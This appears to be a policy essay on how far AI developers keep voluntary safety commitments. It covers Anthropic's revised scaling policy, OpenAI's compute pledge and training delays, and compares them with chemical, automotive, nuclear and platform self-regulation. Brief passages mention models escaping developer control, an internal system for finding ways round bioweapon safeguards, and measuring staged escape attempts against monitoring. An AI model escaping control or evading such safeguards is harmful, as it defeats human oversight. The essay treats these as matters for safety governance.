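Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. If a model gained a dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have the stricter safeguards for the corresponding level in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original explanation that the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

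Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy. The pause promise lasted through the first four.

| Version | In force from | Promise to pause | Provision about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic pauses if it can't meet the required safeguards | It may loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kept, in more detailed form | It may lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
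| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Kept | Kept |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped as a general rule | A separate appendix on competitors |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | Not restored | Appendix kept |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, calls the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) the most significant so far. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets its own targets in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) wrote of the targets, "Rather than being hard commitments, these are public goals", and it will grade its own progress towards them.

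Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies ended. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. Third, Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models by itself. It cited a RAND report that judged the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security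 agencies.

An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost also quotes the company citing "heightened competition".

The argument about ambiguous tests is the least convincing of these. Anthropic had already faced an ambiguous case in May 2025, when it switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution, by its own account at reasonable cost. Uncertainty alone therefore did not prevent it from keeping the rule. The obstacle was the next level of safeguards, which would cost far more and might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic kept the promise while it was affordable and changed it before it became very expensive, as one would expect from the invented example.

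Anthropic did reject one of the worst alternatives, which was to keep the pause promise but define the remaining safety levels so loosely that it would always pass. It said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing a promise openly, with reasons, is more honest than keeping it in name only, and it leaves outsiders better informed, though no safer.

### Who held the rope

Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what people understood it to have promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the revision from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The essay concedes that many people understood the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

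In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. This works because the crew control the rope and have blocked their ears, so the song doesn't tempt them. Anthropic's leadership, by contrast, could release itself from its voluntary commitments by publishing a new document.

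In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. By the critic's account, the employees contrasted the policy with vaguer statements about not pushing AI capabilities forward, and told the critic to hold Anthropic to it. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the concession in the essay. If staff used the policy to reassure people while its text allowed the company to withdraw, Anthropic got some of the benefit of a binding promise without making one.

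In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded all AI laboratories' safety promises were worthless. If so, Anthropic bears only part of the damage to trust, and other companies bear the rest. The commercial cost to Anthropic seems to have been modest, since its stock market listing nine months later was a great success. The people most upset by the policy change were mostly not its customers.

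Weaker promises may be easier to keep. One of the first roadmap goals was to build an internal system that could find ways round Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027. This is a good result on a hard research problem, though Anthropic judged its own success. But the goal took only staff time and computing power and never required Anthropic to hold back a product, so it is a poor guide to what the company would do if a goal required that.

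### OpenAI's fifth

OpenAI's most concrete promise came in July 2023, when it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to its team on controlling superintelligent AI. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, so OpenAI benefited from the promise immediately and could provide the compute later.

The promise was hardest to keep in the first year, when chips were scarce and ChatGPT was growing quickly. Every chip the Superalignment team used was one that OpenAI couldn't use to serve customers or train its next model. The team never received the fifth of computing power it was promised, and Fortune's sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more. They also said that the company never made clear whether the share meant a fifth of the machines for four years or a total that OpenAI could spread over those years however it liked.

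When Jan Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. Moving safety researchers into other teams can be sensible, because it lets them work closer to the models. But it also makes the promised 20% of compute almost impossible to check, since someone has to decide which experiments count as alignment research. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much it delivered.

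The promise became much easier to keep as OpenAI's computing capacity grew, because the words "to date" had fixed the amount in July 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. OpenAI could therefore still honour a generous reading of its promise, at little expense, before the four years end in July 2027. But the researchers who needed the chips in 2023 left long ago. A schedule with a minimum amount for each quarter would have made the promise harder to postpone.

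### If a rival goes first

A developer is most likely to break a safety promise when a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards, and some companies' policies make an exception for this. Anthropic wrote in the 2024 version of its policy that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards," because its own addition to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." Its conditions included confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment, and checking that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google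 DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

The best argument for these clauses is that a careful company's sacrifice may achieve nothing. If a rival has already released a model that can help someone make a pathogen, an attacker can use that model, and the careful company loses customers, staff and influence for little benefit. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same problem. It says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down together possible.

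The argument that a company's model adds negligible risk is stronger for some dangers than for others. A second model that can help with a pathogen may add little risk if an equally capable one is already available to anyone. But a second developer's weights could also be stolen, and a second model might also escape its developer's control. If each model had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 2% with two models. A company that used its clause because it considered its added risk negligible would need to explain which kind of danger it meant.

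A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival does can also spread one company's failure to the others. Suppose five developers have such clauses, and each independently has a 90% chance of getting through a given year without being the first to relax its safeguards. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A company might also misjudge what a rival has done, because rivals don't publish all their safeguards and because it makes this judgement when it has a product of its own to launch.

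A clause that releases a company from its promise when a rival launches makes the promise more believable, because it removes the case where the company would gain most from breaking it. In the invented example, the rival's launch raised the gain from 2 to 10. A company with this clause has promised to run its tests only while the gain is 2, so we can be fairly confident that it will run them. But the promise doesn't protect users during a race.

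Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved this subject to an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Version 3.1 (2026) and the current Version 3.4 (2026) also contain. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would aim to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This usefully reverses the old clause, since a leader has room to wait. But Anthropic decides whether it is leading, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has written that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could reasonably conclude in almost any month that its lead was too small to allow a delay.

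### Six weeks in November

Nine months after dropping the pause promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

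The decision was consistent with what Amodei had been saying. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

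Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial in a close race. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect on the world. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research, so its staff and existing models continue to work towards the next advance.

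Anthropic gave up roughly six weeks, at least on one project, while everybody else gained 2 to 3 days. A delay could hurt a company a great deal and do the world little good. Anthropic's loss is the more relevant figure for judging whether it will keep future promises, but that loss is quite hard to establish.

A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks refining the results anyway. Nothing public rules this out. Another reader replied that Anthropic was making other costly changes, and these are harder to explain as routine. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving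 more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A newly listed company's share price moves for many reasons, so the announcement may not have caused the rise. If it did, shareholders thought the delay was good for the company, which makes the delay a weaker signal of willingness to sacrifice.

By Spence's reasoning, keeping a costly promise shows that a company is careful only if a careless company would lose by doing the same. Suppose keeping the promise means a delay that costs any company 5, and a careful company values the extra safety at 4 while a careless one doesn't value it at all. If being thought careful is worth 3 in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators, the careful company gains 2 by delaying and the careless one would lose 2. Only the careful company delays, so outsiders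 can tell which company is careful. If being thought careful is worth 6, the careless company also gains 1 by delaying, so both delay and outsiders can't tell them apart.

Amodei's main strategy, the "Race to the Top", relies on rewards from staff, customers and the media to push companies to copy good practices. But the better those rewards work, the less a company's good behaviour shows about its motives. That may not matter while the rewards continue, since a careless company that behaves well for the sake of its share price still behaves well. It matters a lot if the rewards stop, because such a company would then have lost its reason to behave well.

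Even so, the delay should make a reasonable observer trust Anthropic a little more. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% chance that the company would hold back a model at serious cost. Suppose also that a company that would hold back had a 60% chance of announcing a delay like this one, and that a company that wouldn't had a 30% chance, because it would also benefit from good publicity just after a stock market listing and just before a new Congress. The observer should then raise the estimate to 67%. If the 30% were 10% instead, the estimate would be 86%. Most of the disagreement about the announcement is about how likely a company that wouldn't hold back at serious cost would be to announce such a delay.

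A company that accepts this delay shows that it will give up 2, but not that it would accept a much harder delay. A company also protects its reputation because it expects to use it later. Another of StanislavKrym's readers didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because he would lose a lot of trust for very little. This argument is reassuring about 2026, but its exception is worrying for the end of the race. If a company thinks it is about to build something that makes customers and critics unimportant, its loss from being exposed could fall well below 6 just as its gain from breaking its promise rises far above 10.

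Amodei also made a promise that would test this: for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In Lifland's model, this pause would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated a 37-day delay to superintelligence. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure doesn't independently support Lifland's.

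By these estimates, the two-week wait would do far more than the six-week delay. But Anthropic would have to repeat it with every important model, including the ones that could speed up its research most. Anthropic adopted the wait "as an experiment", so it could stop without breaking its word. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow down to about 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was milder, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

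Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, which could do more for its credibility than either delay. If these evaluators can see when a new model enters research use and can say so publicly, the public is much more likely to learn of a broken 14-day promise. In the invented example, though, even guaranteed exposure wasn't enough without a legal penalty.

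### When companies don't believe the law

A legal duty can have the same weakness as a promise. The penalty of 5 made the company comply only because the company was sure it would have to pay. Let q be the chance that the law is still in force and that someone enforces it. If a breach is certain to be exposed, the company obeys only if 6 + 5q is more than 10, so q has to be above 0.8. A company that sees a one in four chance that the law will be repealed, or that the attorney general will choose not to enforce it, will break the law.

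In April 2024, for example, Congress passed a law barring app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the order several times while his administration arranged a sale. Apple and Google had removed the app when the law took effect, but restored it in February after the attorney general assured them in writing that they wouldn't be liable.

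Apple and Google were cautious about TikTok in January, before they changed their minds. TikTok had about 170 million American users, which put the maximum penalty at around $850 billion, so even a small chance of enforcement was frightening. A large penalty can make up for a low probability of enforcement, but SB 53's maximum fine is far too small to do this.

AI companies have reasons to doubt that today's rules will last. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office, New York cut its maximum fines before its law took effect, and Congress may override the state laws. Amodei opposes most such overrides and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. Developers who expect a weaker federal law may put off expensive compliance work, while those who expect a stricter Congress after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections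 have a reason to start early.

Enforcement can be time-inconsistent too. The EU can threaten to withdraw a dangerous model from the market. But if hospitals and thousands of businesses already depend on that model, withdrawing it would hurt them, and officials might settle for a warning. The company can anticipate this, just as people who build on a flood plain can anticipate that the government will protect them later. A regulator can reduce this problem by threatening smaller penalties that it would be willing to use, such as daily fines, or by acting before a model has many users.

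Laws still have one large advantage, which is that they are harder to undo. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and each time it needed only its own approval. Undoing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature and the governor's signature, or an act of Congress. The gridlock that makes AI laws hard to pass also protects existing ones from repeal, although prosecutors may still choose not to enforce them.

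A law that applies to every developer can also reduce the temptation to break it. In the example, the company gained 10 from skipping its tests because it was racing a rival. If the rival has to run the same tests, the gain may fall back towards 2, and then a 50% chance of exposure is enough to deter the company, even without a fine. But if the company expects the rival to ignore the law and get away with it, the gain is 10 again, and the company has the same reason to skip its tests as it had under a voluntary promise.

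## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

The White House commitments of July 2023 are little more than three years old, too recent to show what companies do when a promise stays expensive for a decade. Chemical manufacturers, carmakers, nuclear utilities and online platforms made voluntary commitments earlier, and researchers or officials have measured what followed.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

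In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the leak hurt them all. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

Members promised to follow six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel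 members but had never done so for failing to meet the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. This was possible because US factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary programme. The sample covered 3,606 chemical factories owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business. They counted a factory as dirty relative to similar factories if it emitted more than predicted.

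Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have cited a large improvement without mentioning that non-members had done better. In one comparison, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2.

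The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox compared companies only with their own past performance, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during those years, so that test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001, adjusted for the kinds of company that joined, are less favourable to members and put their plants about 16% above comparable plants in toxicity-weighted pollution.

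The results were better for accidents than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code can spread good practice among companies that already want to avoid the harm.

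The industry responded to King and Lenox's research by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (quoted in the Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. This is the closest precedent for the auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire, and the results are discouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

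Both tests could have missed a small benefit. But the certifiers' job was to confirm that a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one and still pollute. The AI auditors check that controls work as the company intends, which has the same weakness.

The programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members, it is unclear how much of that fall the programme caused.

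### European carmakers and the 140-gram promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, told the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was a 25% cut from the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. Japanese and Korean manufacturers accepted the same target for 2009, and the three groups together sold about 90% of the EU's cars. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) explains that the companies wanted to avoid legislation. The agreement was therefore much the kind of bargain that Segerson and Miceli modelled.

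Monitoring was fairly easy because every new model went through an official emissions test, and the Commission reported on progress each year. But each association had only a collective target, so a maker of heavy cars could hope that other companies' small cars would bring down the average. There was no fine for missing the target, and the only sanction was the legislation that the commitment was meant to prevent.

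By 2003, eight years into a thirteen-year period, average emissions had fallen by almost 12%, less than half the promised cut. New cars sold in the EU averaged about 154 grams in 2008, down about 32 grams from 1995, or 70% of the promised 46-gram cut. Even that figure overstates the promise's effect. The campaign group Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) describes carmakers bringing out fuel-saving models in 2008 in reaction to the coming law, record oil prices and new emissions-based car taxes.

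The law passed in April 2009 set a limit of 130 grams for the average new car (European Parliament, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, 2009). Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and faced fines of up to €95 per excess gram for every car sold. The threat behind the 1998 promise was therefore real, but it took eleven years to become law and fourteen to start binding anyone, and the law didn't apply in full until 2015. The Commission stopped checking progress towards the old promises because the law had superseded them (European Commission, 2009). It never formally judged the Japanese and Korean companies against their 2009 deadline.

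The law looks far more successful than the promise in official tests, but those tests overstated the fall in emissions. Official emissions fell to about 120 grams by 2015, comfortably below the limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars on the road emitted about 9% more than in the official test in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. On those figures, real emissions fell by only about 8% over that period, compared with 30% in the official tests. Fines gave carmakers a stronger reason to do well on the test, and some found it easier to improve their test results than to reduce their cars' emissions on the road. The same could happen with any AI safety standard that relies on a fixed set of tests developers know in advance.

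### Nuclear utilities that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, beyond what the law required, and later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is named for the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

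INPO's main tool is inspection by people who do the same job elsewhere. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, describes the process. A team visits each plant about every two years. A full review has traditionally taken 18 to 25 people, including engineers on loan from other utilities. The reviewers watch operators deal with simulated emergencies, look at maintenance and training, and compare what they see with standards that often exceed the legal minimum. The plant gets an overall score from 1 to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the result in person. Utilities were expected to lend about 650 people for short assignments of this kind in 2025.

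A poor performer gets closer monitoring and a recovery plan. If it doesn't respond, INPO's head takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which senior executives gave it more power, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

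A poor INPO evaluation can also raise a utility's insurance costs. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement electricity. Because the utilities own the insurer, each has a reason to want the others inspected honestly. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute to the damages from a severe accident at any other plant, up to about $160 million per reactor.

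INPO has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to close. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of inspecting plants itself. But if INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that the utility hasn't reported, it must make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

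US nuclear plants now run very reliably. The median plant can supply more than 93% of its potential output, and worker accident rates and radiation doses are near record lows. It is harder to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every US nuclear utility belongs, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The two layers of inspection did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had, over a period of years, eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

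The arrangement also leaves the public with little information. INPO keeps its reports confidential, arguing that staff would be less candid if outsiders could read them. GAO found about 12 times in two years when the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices anyway. Under INPO, companies therefore answer to their peers and, to some extent, to a regulator, but they answer little to the people who live near the plants.

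After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### From a code on disinformation to the Digital Services Act

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of promises by online platforms and advertisers. Reviewers, including the European Commission, complained that it was vague, lacked measurable objectives and had no independent verification. A stronger version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Large platforms had to report every six months on a standard form, but they still faced no penalty for poor reporting.

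For *But did they really?* (2024), Mündges and Park led a team that read all 859 pages of the first reports and graded each answer as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3).

| Platform company | Measures missing written information | Measures missing data | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
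| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Instagram answered a question about tools for teaching users to think critically by describing a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its fact-checking labels but offered little evidence. Twitter left much of its form empty and withdrew from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. The grades for these reports measure how well companies reported, so they can't show whether users saw less disinformation.

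A second evaluation, EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), covered Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok in the first half of 2024. It found that most major platforms were struggling with their fact-checking obligations, according to Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed to EU Code*.

By then the code was about to gain legal weight. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the code has been a benchmark for judging whether a signatory meets that duty since 1 July 2025, and independent auditors check signatories' adherence every year. Signing is still voluntary, as it is for the EU's code for AI models.

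In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the Act, Axios reported. A platform could make such a promise while there was no penalty for breaking it, then withdraw it once penalties became possible. The new system may therefore improve compliance but leave companies with weaker commitments.

A platform that leaves the code is still bound by the Act, however. The first major fine under the Act, €120 million, went to X, formerly Twitter, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. X was fined for a misleading verification badge and transparency failures rather than for disinformation.

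The Act also makes platforms publish their risk assessments and the auditors' reports, so outsiders can see more than they could under a purely voluntary code. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, find these documents long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Still, the White House accord doesn't require AI companies to publish as much.

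### Who joins, and how much they promised

Evidence of this kind is easy to misread, partly because companies choose whether to join. Suppose careful companies cut pollution by 8% a year and careless ones by 2%, whether or not they join a programme. If only the careful companies join, members' annual cuts will be 6 percentage points larger than non-members' even if the programme does nothing. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments have this problem, because the companies with the highest scores already had safety staff when they signed.

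Responsible Care had the opposite bias, because it attracted dirty companies. Some may have joined for protection, since a member accused of negligence could say that it followed the industry's code. Dirty companies also have more cheap improvements left to make, which should have helped members look good. King and Lenox adjusted for this using how dirty each company was at the start.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran dealt with selection differently. They needed a factor that pushed companies to join but had no direct effect on accidents, and chose pressure from pollution regulators. If companies under more pressure join more often and then have fewer accidents, the programme is a likely cause. The method fails if that pressure also made managers more careful about accidents, which is quite possible.

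High compliance can be misleading too. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom responded to the finding that states nearly always obey their treaties by arguing that many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They call an agreement deep if it requires a large departure from what the parties would otherwise do, and argue that deep agreements need stronger enforcement because the parties have more to gain by cheating.

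By that measure, a commitment that companies break can achieve more than one they all keep. The chemical association expelled nobody for breaking its codes, and its members' emissions fell no faster than other companies'. The carmakers clearly missed their target but cut emissions by 17%, although some of that cut would have happened without a commitment.

The OECD reached a similar conclusion in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003), a review of programmes in its member countries. Most programmes had met their targets, but only a few had improved the environment much beyond what would have happened anyway. The OECD thought programmes would do better if companies faced a credible threat of other measures. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer's *Reality Check* (2007), a collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, put the typical effect at around 5%.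 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) pooled earlier evaluations in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* and found that participants did no better on average than non-participants.

Researchers still disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that find them quite effective and others that find them useless or harmful. Even if the average effect is near zero, a few programmes may still work well, and it would be useful to know what those have in common.

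### The conditions for success and frontier AI

Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes draw on outside pressure, either from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. They also have impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise their rules. INPO, the strongest of the four cases, had all three and some further advantages.

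| Condition | Responsible Care | Car agreement | INPO | Disinformation code | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No | Yes | Yes, and all belong | Yes, among large platforms | Yes, but not all have signed |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Weak | Very strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Measurable outcomes | Yes, but the codes set no levels | Yes, in official tests | Fairly good | Poor | Poor so far |
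| Inspector with access | Only from 2005 | Official testing of cars | Yes | Auditors since 2025 | Depends on each audit contract |
| Credible regulator | Not behind the codes | A threat that took 11 years | Yes | Since 2025 | Partly in the EU, hardly in the US |

One strong success is weak evidence for a list of conditions for success, especially because INPO met them all at once. Third-party certification did not improve Responsible Care, which at least suggests that inspection alone isn't enough.

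Frontier AI has few firms, but an AI company can stay out of the accord, as Microsoft and Amazon have, and developers in other countries publish capable models that anyone can download. A utility, by contrast, can't run a reactor without a licence or move the reactor abroad.

AI companies share a reputation only up to a point. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that these appear in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe, and AI may be becoming such an industry. A disaster at one developer would probably bring stricter rules for all. But nuclear utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping one another, whereas an AI developer may win customers from a rival that has an accident. Peer inspection would also be hard to copy because a developer would be reluctant to let a rival's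 engineers into its offices for two weeks. An independent body could hire former employees of several developers to do the inspections instead, though each company would still worry about its secrets.

Companies that share a reputation may protect it without reducing the danger. King and Lenox make this point about the chemical industry. Overfishing reduces fishermen's own catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly if the public blames it, and a trade association can try to influence public opinion directly.

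AI safety is hard to measure because the worst outcomes haven't happened, but the nuclear industry had much the same problem. Reactors rarely melt down, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tracks less serious events, such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. AI developers could measure how often models get out of test environments, how long staff take to notice, and what share of staged escape attempts their monitoring catches. An outsider would have to collect these figures, since developers may not disclose every incident.

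AI inspectors may be getting better access than the people who certified chemical plants had. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would have it if they do see what employees see. At the other companies, access depends on audit contracts that outsiders have not read.

The largest difference between the nuclear and AI programmes is the regulator behind them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that ignored the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. The European Commission has a comparable power over AI models but has never used it, and no US authority has one. A developer could ignore a bad audit under the accord without breaking any law.

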